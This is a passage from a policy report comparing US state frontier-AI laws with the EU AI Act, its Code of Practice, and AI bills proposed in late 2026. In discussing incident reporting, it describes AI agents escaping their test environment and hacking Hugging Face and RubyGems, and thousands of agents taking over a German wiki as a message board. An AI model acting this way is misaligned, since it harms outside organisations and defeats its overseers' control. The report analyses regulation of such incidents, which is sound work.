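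The level of detail required in a framework matters most for enforcement, because it determines whether the attorney general can prove a breach. That level is hard to settle in California because the state has no rule-making office like New York's. The attorney general could publish guidance on what counts as a compliant framework, or sue over a vague one and let a judge decide. Otherwise the legislature would have to amend the law.

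Better evaluation would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. If independent evaluators had had an accepted test for long-range autonomy, the attorney general could have asked them whether the model passed it, instead of relying on OpenAI's indirect measures. The state will have to compete with developers for people who can do this work. Two people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined developers: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a leader of Newsom's working group, went to Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball went to OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services.

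## How does the European Union define and police the same risks?

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the definition from Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the businesses that build products on a model. The Act sets no casualty threshold and has no exhaustive list of ways the harm could occur.

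Unlike the state laws' definition, the EU's can cover political manipulation, mass discrimination and gradual social damage, but it is vaguer. A Californian developer can compare an estimate with the threshold of 50 casualties, whereas the EU definition has no comparable threshold for how many biased hiring decisions add up to a risk to society as a whole.

### Which models count

The definition doesn't limit which harms count, but they must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission's official text of the classification rule, a model falls into the systemic-risk tier if it has such capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission can do that on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of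 60 independent experts.

The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one. Article 51 also has no revenue test. It would therefore cover both the company with $90 million in revenue whose model could cut power to a city's hospitals and the large developer whose model, trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations, helps a novice make a pathogen. In California, the first company has only baseline duties, and the second can leave that model out of its framework.

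Through designation, the European Commission can cover some of the capable, low-compute models that worried Governor Newsom. The model underlying DeepSeek's R1 was trained with only about a third of the computing power set as the European threshold, but the Commission could bring such a model into the tier. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could not designate a specialised system like the one that proposed 40,000 chemical warfare agents, because that system was not a general-purpose model.

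The Commission can also change the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, whereas in California only the legislature can change the state's threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the EU threshold "initial" and provides for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the tier is still too narrow. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk is the risk that one institution's failure will spread to others, so it depends more on how institutions are connected than on how powerful any one of them is. An older model that thousands of employers use could discriminate on a huge scale without matching the most advanced models in any capability. Several mediocre models trained on similar data could fail at the same time. The act's definition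 misses both risks because neither is specific to the most advanced models. The paper favors the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and lists systemic risks by type of harm.

That is a strong objection to the label "systemic", but a weaker one to the rule if the tier is meant to address dangers that only the best models create. A mediocre model, for example, probably cannot give a novice expert help with a nerve agent. The act's other parts and ordinary equality law may deal with discrimination better.

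### From no rules to a top tier

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use. A system for screening job applicants was high-risk, for example, but a spam filter was not. A model with no particular use did not clearly fit any category. The Council added a section on general-purpose systems in December 2022 but left the Commission to define most of the duties later.

ChatGPT had come out a week earlier, and by June 2023 the Parliament wanted much broader rules. Its text required the provider of a foundation model of any size to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Under the act, a "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. This was the broadest version the EU considered, because it named more harms than the final definition and had no computation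 threshold.

The negotiations nearly failed over binding rules for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such rules. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, with codes of conduct, published descriptions of each model, and no penalties at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, as the California Chamber of Commerce did about SB 1047 the following year. France and Germany also each had a young developer to consider, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

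The December compromise imposed documentation and copyright duties on providers of all general-purpose models, but only those with models in the top tier had to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but their codes were kept as a way for companies to show that they comply with binding law. The list of harms no longer named the environment or democracy, which were instead covered by the phrase "society as a whole".

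So the first narrowing reduced the number of models covered far more than the number of harms, whereas California's September 2025 amendments reduced both.

### How six risks became four

The act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail, and the Code of Practice supplies the rest. Independent experts wrote the Code in stages, with drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and a final version on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

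The first draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination was still on the compulsory list in December. The March draft moved it to the further risks that a provider might consider, and no longer listed automated research separately.

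The final Code has four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Automated research is still covered as part of loss of control, which can arise from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". Discrimination is still mentioned, but only as an example. The Code has five broad types of risk, taken from the act's definition. Signatories must list possible risks under these types. The roughly twenty suggested starting points include major accidents, privacy, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. Each signatory then decides which risks are systemic for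 its model.

That decision narrows the scope a second time. A provider can conclude that its model discriminates no more than older models do, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and assess that risk no further, though it can't set aside biological weapons in the same way.

Rights groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected in the spring of 2025 that protection of fundamental rights was becoming optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act, including Brando Benifei, told the Commission that a code should not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed. They had a point, because the act outranks the Code. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of complying with the act, so a provider that ignored mass discrimination could still be in breach. But regulators with limited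 time will probably start with the four risks on the list.

Companies complained that the Code was too strict. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Neither company's main complaint was about the dropped risks. The wording of Article 3(65) gave the drafters a defensible legal reason for dropping discrimination, which is harder to see as "specific" to frontier models than novel pathogens are.

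The European Commission does not seem to regard the status of fundamental rights as settled. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued when enforcement began, lists the four specified risks and then adds "threats to fundamental rights".

Even after being narrowed twice, the European list is wider than the American one. The table reuses some hypothetical cases from earlier sections and adds one on hiring. In each case, the provider has signed the Code and its tests have revealed the danger.

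| Case | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A gang closely supervises a model's attack on a payment network | Not covered | Must assess, as cyber offence |
| A party uses 10 million fake accounts to win an election | Not covered | Must assess, as harmful manipulation |
| A developer hands most of its AI research to a model | Arguable | Must assess, as loss of control |
| A flaw in a model corrupts $3 billion worth of bank records | Not covered | Provider decides; critical sectors are an example |
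| A model gives expert help with a truck bomb | Not covered | Provider decides; public security is a listed type |
| Hiring tools built on one model reject qualified women across Europe | Not covered | Provider decides; non-discrimination is an example |

The gang's attack shows the difference most clearly, because the state laws don't cover an attack once a human approves each step. The Code does cover it if the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to attack, or makes their attacks significantly worse. The Code applies the same test to public information, which California excludes. A model that repeats a published method for making a virus may still make it easier for a novice to produce one, and the provider has to find out how much easier.

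### More than a promise to follow one's own plan

A signatory has to write a safety framework, as in California, but the provider must also set criteria for acceptable risk, test the model against them, and, if the risk is too high, add safeguards and reassess. SB 53 requires a developer to describe such a process and then follow that description.

The Code also calls for outside testing of the model itself, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators examine a new model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. Under the Code, 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for most evaluations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval,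 while California's attorney general may need a subpoena to get an unredacted copy.

Providers still do a good deal of self-assessment. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and although they have to justify them, a company with a high tolerance for danger could write lenient ones. In the EU, however, the AI Office can disagree and order changes.

### When must a provider report?

Article 55 of the act requires providers in the top tier to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

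- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Suppose again that a thief copies the weights of a pathogen-capable model in March and three people fall ill in October. Under the Code, the first report is due in March, within five days, while California's 15-day reporting period starts in October at the earliest.

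The reports are also fuller. The first must cover the chain of events, the harm, the victims and the company's response, and mark what the company doesn't yet know. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. This resembles the short early notice and later full report that Arnold and Llerena wanted for California, although the first European report must contain more.

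The Code is weak on near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A provider does not have to report a single near miss separately. However, a near miss can oblige the provider to review its framework, and patterns of near misses belong in later incident reports.

### An escape from testing

Going only by the Code's wording, the Hugging Face breach was reportable, because OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on another company and the Code doesn't require that anyone be injured. If OpenAI first learned of its models' role on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the five-day reporting deadline fell on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about it. The deadline was earlier if OpenAI knew before 16 July.

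The act may not apply to a test at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the act.

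There are also arguments that the law covers unreleased models, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out both positions at length. The European Commission explains that providers must tell it about a top-tier model while the model is still in development, a duty that would be odd if the Commission had no authority over unreleased models. Signatories to the Code are also expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to keep models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law it interprets.

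Article 2(8) also makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions". This exception probably does not cover a model that escapes the laboratory and breaks into a real company, because the act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither planned nor the intended purpose.

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for activity before a model reaches the market is hard to apply to it, and OpenAI may have to report the breach. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have to report it, even though that model was presumably the more dangerous of the two.

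Accounts differ on when the EU learned of the breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of it from "a corporate blog post". But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Even if the official was right, privately informing the Commission is not the same as filing a formal report by a deadline.

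In one of two incidents from May that further test the duty, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German wiki and used it as a message board. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). It would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Code's deadlines do not clearly fit such an event (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026), so "undue delay" is the only test left.

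The other case was an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it when Euractiv asked the Commission in September. The article adds that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The five-day category looks more relevant here, but it is still arguable whether the attack was "serious" and, if the agents were part of an experiment, whether the testing exclusion applies.

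The European duty describes the event better than California's does, but it is less clear that the duty applies. SB 53 clearly covers a finished model that a company is testing internally, but its duty applies only if there is an injury or a material increase in catastrophic risk. The European act would require neither, if a court agreed that it governed the test.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

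The duties for top-tier models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen explains that before such an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

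Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, 3% is about $12 billion, or 12,000 times the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. A company with $2 billion in revenue might skip a safety test to save $20 million in sales, expecting a one-in-four chance of punishment. Its expected fine would be up to $15 million in Europe and $250,000 in California. Refusing to answer a request for information is also an offence in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and the power to punish such refusals would be useful to Rob Bonta in California.

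Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for top-tier providers. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls.

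By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that story, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The European Commission notes on the Scientific Panel's page that the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

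These requests may matter more than the dispute over Article 2(8). Both companies sell models in Europe, so the Commission can ask how they secure and monitor those models, whether or not it has the power to punish an escape from a test. A second obstacle to a fine for the July breach is that the breach happened before the Commission's powers took effect.

Most leading developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta has not signed. Meta must still obey the act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

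The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, appears to have left the catastrophic-risk rules unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's consolidated text marks the omnibus's changes and shows none in Article 51. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published while the package was still under negotiation, concluded that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

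Budget limits and political pressure could still weaken the Commission's powers without any amendment. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible warning. In July the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A maximum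 fine under the AI Act could be many times larger.

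## What would the bills proposed in late 2026 add or take away?

Most of the new proposals in Congress and the California legislature are stricter than the three state laws in force. Several would let a government suspend a dangerous model, which none of those laws allows. But some of the federal proposals would also stop states from enforcing their own rules, including some that Congress might not replace.

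The table is current as of 9 December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the federal bills will probably have to reintroduce them. "Self-improving AI" means AI that does the research needed to build better AI. Developers call this recursive self-improvement.

| Text | Status | What it targets | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
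| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 4 June; not introduced | Catastrophic risks | Audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduction 23 July; revised version by early December | Mass harm by listed routes | Commerce Department can suspend a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Leak 16 October; not introduced | Imminent mass harm by listed routes | Commerce Department can ask a court to block a model |
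| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduction September; not passed | What a system can do | Outright ban |
| California AB 1 | Introduction 7 December | Mass harm and self-improving AI | State can suspend a model |
| California SB 27 | Introduction 7 December | The pace of AI research | Limits on computing power for research |
| California SB 11 | Introduction 7 December | Self-improving AI | Temporary moratorium |
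| California SB 13 | Introduction 7 December | How developers build models | Oversight by outside evaluators |

### A federal standard and a three-year freeze

The Great American AI Act draft, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would impose federal duties and freeze state law. It focuses on frontier developers and leaves out most businesses that deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits every six months.

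In exchange, the draft bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* put it. That phrase describes most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because all three regulate the companies that train models. The ban would also cover future state laws of this kind.

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Obernolte said the draft would build "a clear federal framework" that promotes innovation and protects Americans from emerging risks. House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

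Although three years is short for a statute, it is a long time in AI law. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 only about two years and four months before the draft came out.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It keeps the casualty and damage thresholds but adds "cyber weapon" to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it covers any help with such a weapon that is "not publicly available".

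The term "cyber weapon" in the FRONTIER Act would close the gap that California's September 2025 amendments opened. If a gang attacks a payment network with malware that a model wrote, the state definitions do not apply as long as the gang approves each step. Under the FRONTIER Act, that approval would not matter, just as it does not matter for a nerve agent. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", but malware that destroys $2 billion worth of data would probably count as one.

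The bill would also change what developers must report. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so would any "loss of control" of a model. Developers would have 72 hours to report either one. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified, since OpenAI's models left their test environment without permission. The clause on weights is as broad as the one in California's July 2025 draft, so it could produce the same false alarms.

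**Developers would fall into three tiers.** The lowest tier would cover any company that trains a frontier model. These companies would have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents. The two higher tiers would depend on revenue and AI development spending, both measured over the previous three years. A large developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

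Counting spending helps to identify companies that have invested heavily but sold little. But the bill requires companies to meet both the spending and revenue conditions, so a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. These four invented companies have all trained a frontier model.

| Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
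|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | Baseline duties | Lowest tier |
| $300 million | $1.5 billion | Baseline duties | Large |
| $2 billion | $600 million | Full duties | Lowest tier |
| $20 billion | $40 billion | Full duties | Very large |

The first company would have to report a theft or an escape within 72 hours, but it would not need a safety framework until it had sold more than $50 million in products in three years. The second company would gain duties, and the third would lose them.

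A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to choose thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better methods allow a company to train an equally dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2029, the Under Secretary could not bring that model under the law.

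**Judging whether safeguards are good enough.** Large developers would need a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and an annual audit of whether they follow it. SB 53 has no such minimum requirements and no audit. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Illinois does not require its auditors to assess adequacy.

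Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up drug research, but thinks it might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If the yearly chance of the epidemic is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year and the model passes. It would pass until the chance reached 1 in 200. Many people would not accept a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a million deaths to save 5,000 lives a year, and a verifier has some room to choose the estimates that produce the result.

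The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and breaking one wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

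This power extends to small companies. Under the amended RAISE Act, the developer with $90 million in revenue may release its model even though its tests show that the model could black out a city's hospitals. The Secretary could stop the release under the FRONTIER Act, but would first have to find out about the danger. A developer in the lowest tier has no framework, and its public report has to cover only risk assessments made under a framework. The verifiers who must alert the Secretary to an imminent danger within 72 hours work only for very large developers.

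Ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million each, as in California. Every day would count as a separate violation, whereas SB 53 leaves that question open. State attorneys general could sue too, if they had opted in to receive reports.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. According to Stanciuc, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

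California's SB 53 uses these numbers to determine which risks a developer has to write about, and they are fairly low for that purpose. Anthropic's draft applies the same numbers to when the government may step in. Under the draft, a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably not justify blocking a model unless officials could show that something far worse was about to follow. The FRONTIER Act has the same limitation, because its emergency orders rely on the same figures.

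The procedure angered safety advocates most. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court before it could block anything, and no other agency could suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order without going to court. The Secretary would normally have to notify the company first and give it a chance to be heard and fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger was too imminent. If officials learned that a model was helping someone make a pathogen, the Secretary could therefore stop it the same day, whereas under Anthropic's draft it could remain available until a judge ruled.

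Courts can rule within hours in an emergency, so the difference is smaller than some critics implied. There is also a reasonable argument for involving a judge early. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so an official with a political grudge could keep a product off the market for up to 45 days. The bill also makes its own procedure the only one that any federal official, including the president, may use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so critics of Anthropic's similar clause should object to this one too.

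The second complaint was about the evaluators who check the models. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer pointed out that they would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This seems right, because the developer would choose and pay them. Licensing would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a developer would still pick its own licensed verifier. As a deterrent, a verifier could also lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

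Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that the wording of its pre-emption clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. As drafted, the clause would displace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Rewriting it would not by itself resolve the objections about the court petition or the evaluators.

Anthropic supported SB 53, a state law that consists largely of disclosure and incident reporting requirements, but its leaked draft would have displaced both.

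### Banning a capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A superintelligent system would be illegal even if nobody could say how it might cause harm. SB 1047 as introduced was also based on capabilities, but it defined each "hazardous capability" as the ability to cause a particular kind of disaster.

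This avoids having to predict routes to harm, but it makes the definition of the capability critical. A developer could legally come very close to superintelligence if the list of precursors is too short, while too long a list will include products already on sale. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on self-improving AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

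### California's AB 1

California's legislature opened its new session on 7 December with more than a dozen AI bills, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced, would rewrite SB 53.

AB 1 restores or exceeds much of what the September 2025 amendments removed. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) compares it with SB 53 and finds that it lowers the computation threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the European Union's, and treats self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. The large company whose model used 3 × 10^25 operations and can guide a novice through making a pathogen would therefore have to address that model in its framework. AB 1 would probably also cover the developer that hands most of its AI research to a model, which is an arguable case under all three state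 laws.

AB 1 would use a developer's spending, instead of its revenue, to decide who has the fullest duties. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official summary of the bill, defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. All four companies in the table above, including the one with no revenue, would qualify if most of their spending went on frontier models. AB 1 would therefore cover the kind of well-funded laboratory that the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves out.

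Developers would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. That goes well beyond the monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to add in August.

AB 1 would also take the choice of evaluator away from the developer by having the state assign evaluators to work inside each large company. This addresses Bullock's worry about a race to the cheapest check more directly than licensing does, but the state would have to find enough skilled people to place in every large company. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

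Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not only before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 1047 would have prohibited dangerous releases in advance, whereas AB 1 would let officials intervene when they see a danger. They could respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but only if they were willing to use the power.

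### How SB 27 would regulate the pace of development

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit how quickly developers can make models more capable, whether or not anyone can identify the harm a particular model might do. The state laws instead list harmful outcomes and require developers to assess whether a model could cause them.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main limits, which would both take effect on 1 April 2027. They would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion in a year on frontier AI research and development and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they describe the bill's weaknesses in detail.

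The first limit caps the share of a company's computing power that it may use for frontier research. The bill does not yet give a percentage. If the cap were 30%, a company using 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for research would have to cut that to 30,000. If it then doubled its total to 200,000 chips, it could use 60,000 for research again. A cap that halves the share would therefore set back a company's research by about the time it needs to double its chips, which is one year if the number doubles annually. The computing power used for research could still grow as the company added chips.

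The other limit is a waiting period that starts when a company last changes a model's weights. During this period, the company could test the model, sell it or use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate AI research. With a three-month wait, a company that finished a model on 1 June could not use it to automate research on the next one until 1 September. The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the creation of the next, so that people have more time to examine each model before it helps create another.

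A limit on pace would be much easier to enforce. To show that OpenAI had broken its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, California might have had to prove that the model could work independently for long periods, which nobody has a reliable way to test. To enforce the cap, the state would only have to show that a figure such as 34% was above the 30% limit.

Developers could choose their own method of measuring the 34%, and those with a wide mix of chips would have the most room to produce a favourable figure. SB 27 requires monthly reports on how companies allocate their computing power, but independent checks of those reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

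Lifland and colleagues think the most serious loophole is the exemption for models below 10^25 operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new small model can outperform an older large one, so a company could avoid the wait by using small models for its research. A company might also leave research to others. A start-up could buy access to a new model on 2 June and use it for AI research immediately, while the developer waited until September, and the results might reach the developer.

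Limits on pace also cannot replace a list of harms. A company could stay under the cap and still build a model that helps novices make pathogens, or exceed it with research that endangers nobody. The case for SB 27 rests on the belief that fast progress is itself dangerous because safety work cannot keep up. Someone who doubts that will see the bill as a burdensome restriction on harmless research.

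From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that the office would first have to make certain findings. Each day of a violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

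The timetable is ambitious, because Californian bills normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house agree that the matter is urgent, and the session doesn't begin in earnest until 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). But Lifland and colleagues worry that even April could be too late, since they think AI may be able to replace top human AI researchers during 2027.

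Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 11 would go further than SB 27 and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Another of his bills, apparently SB 13, would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the senators' package also includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

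AB 1 and SB 27 have unusual support for bills this strict. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor both. Mowshowitz endorses both, although he writes that he would not have backed a bill like SB 27 a year ago. He also lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcome the bills, though this does not mean their employers support them. One of the OpenAI employees likes AB 1 but has doubts about SB 27's cap. Governor Newsom and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, both favour new AI rules, but that does not commit Becerra to signing these bills.

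### What one pre-emption clause could do to a state audit

A federal law could make much of this irrelevant. If Congress enacted the July text of the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, Section 9 would stop states from enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reporting.

Illinois's annual audit, due to start in 2028, clearly falls within the second area. The clause has exceptions for laws of general application, for rules on businesses and people who use AI, for the protection of children and for a state's own purchases. None of these exceptions fits a law aimed at frontier developers. Illinois could argue that a duty it enacted in 2026 is not "new", but the sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law, SB 315, among those the bill would displace, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

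The effect would depend on the company. The company with $20 billion in revenue would exchange its Illinois audit for a federal audit with very similar wording, and a verifier would also judge whether its safeguards are adequate. That would be a clear gain in safety. The company with $2 billion in revenue and $600 million in AI spending would lose its Illinois audit and get nothing in return, because it falls into the lowest federal tier.

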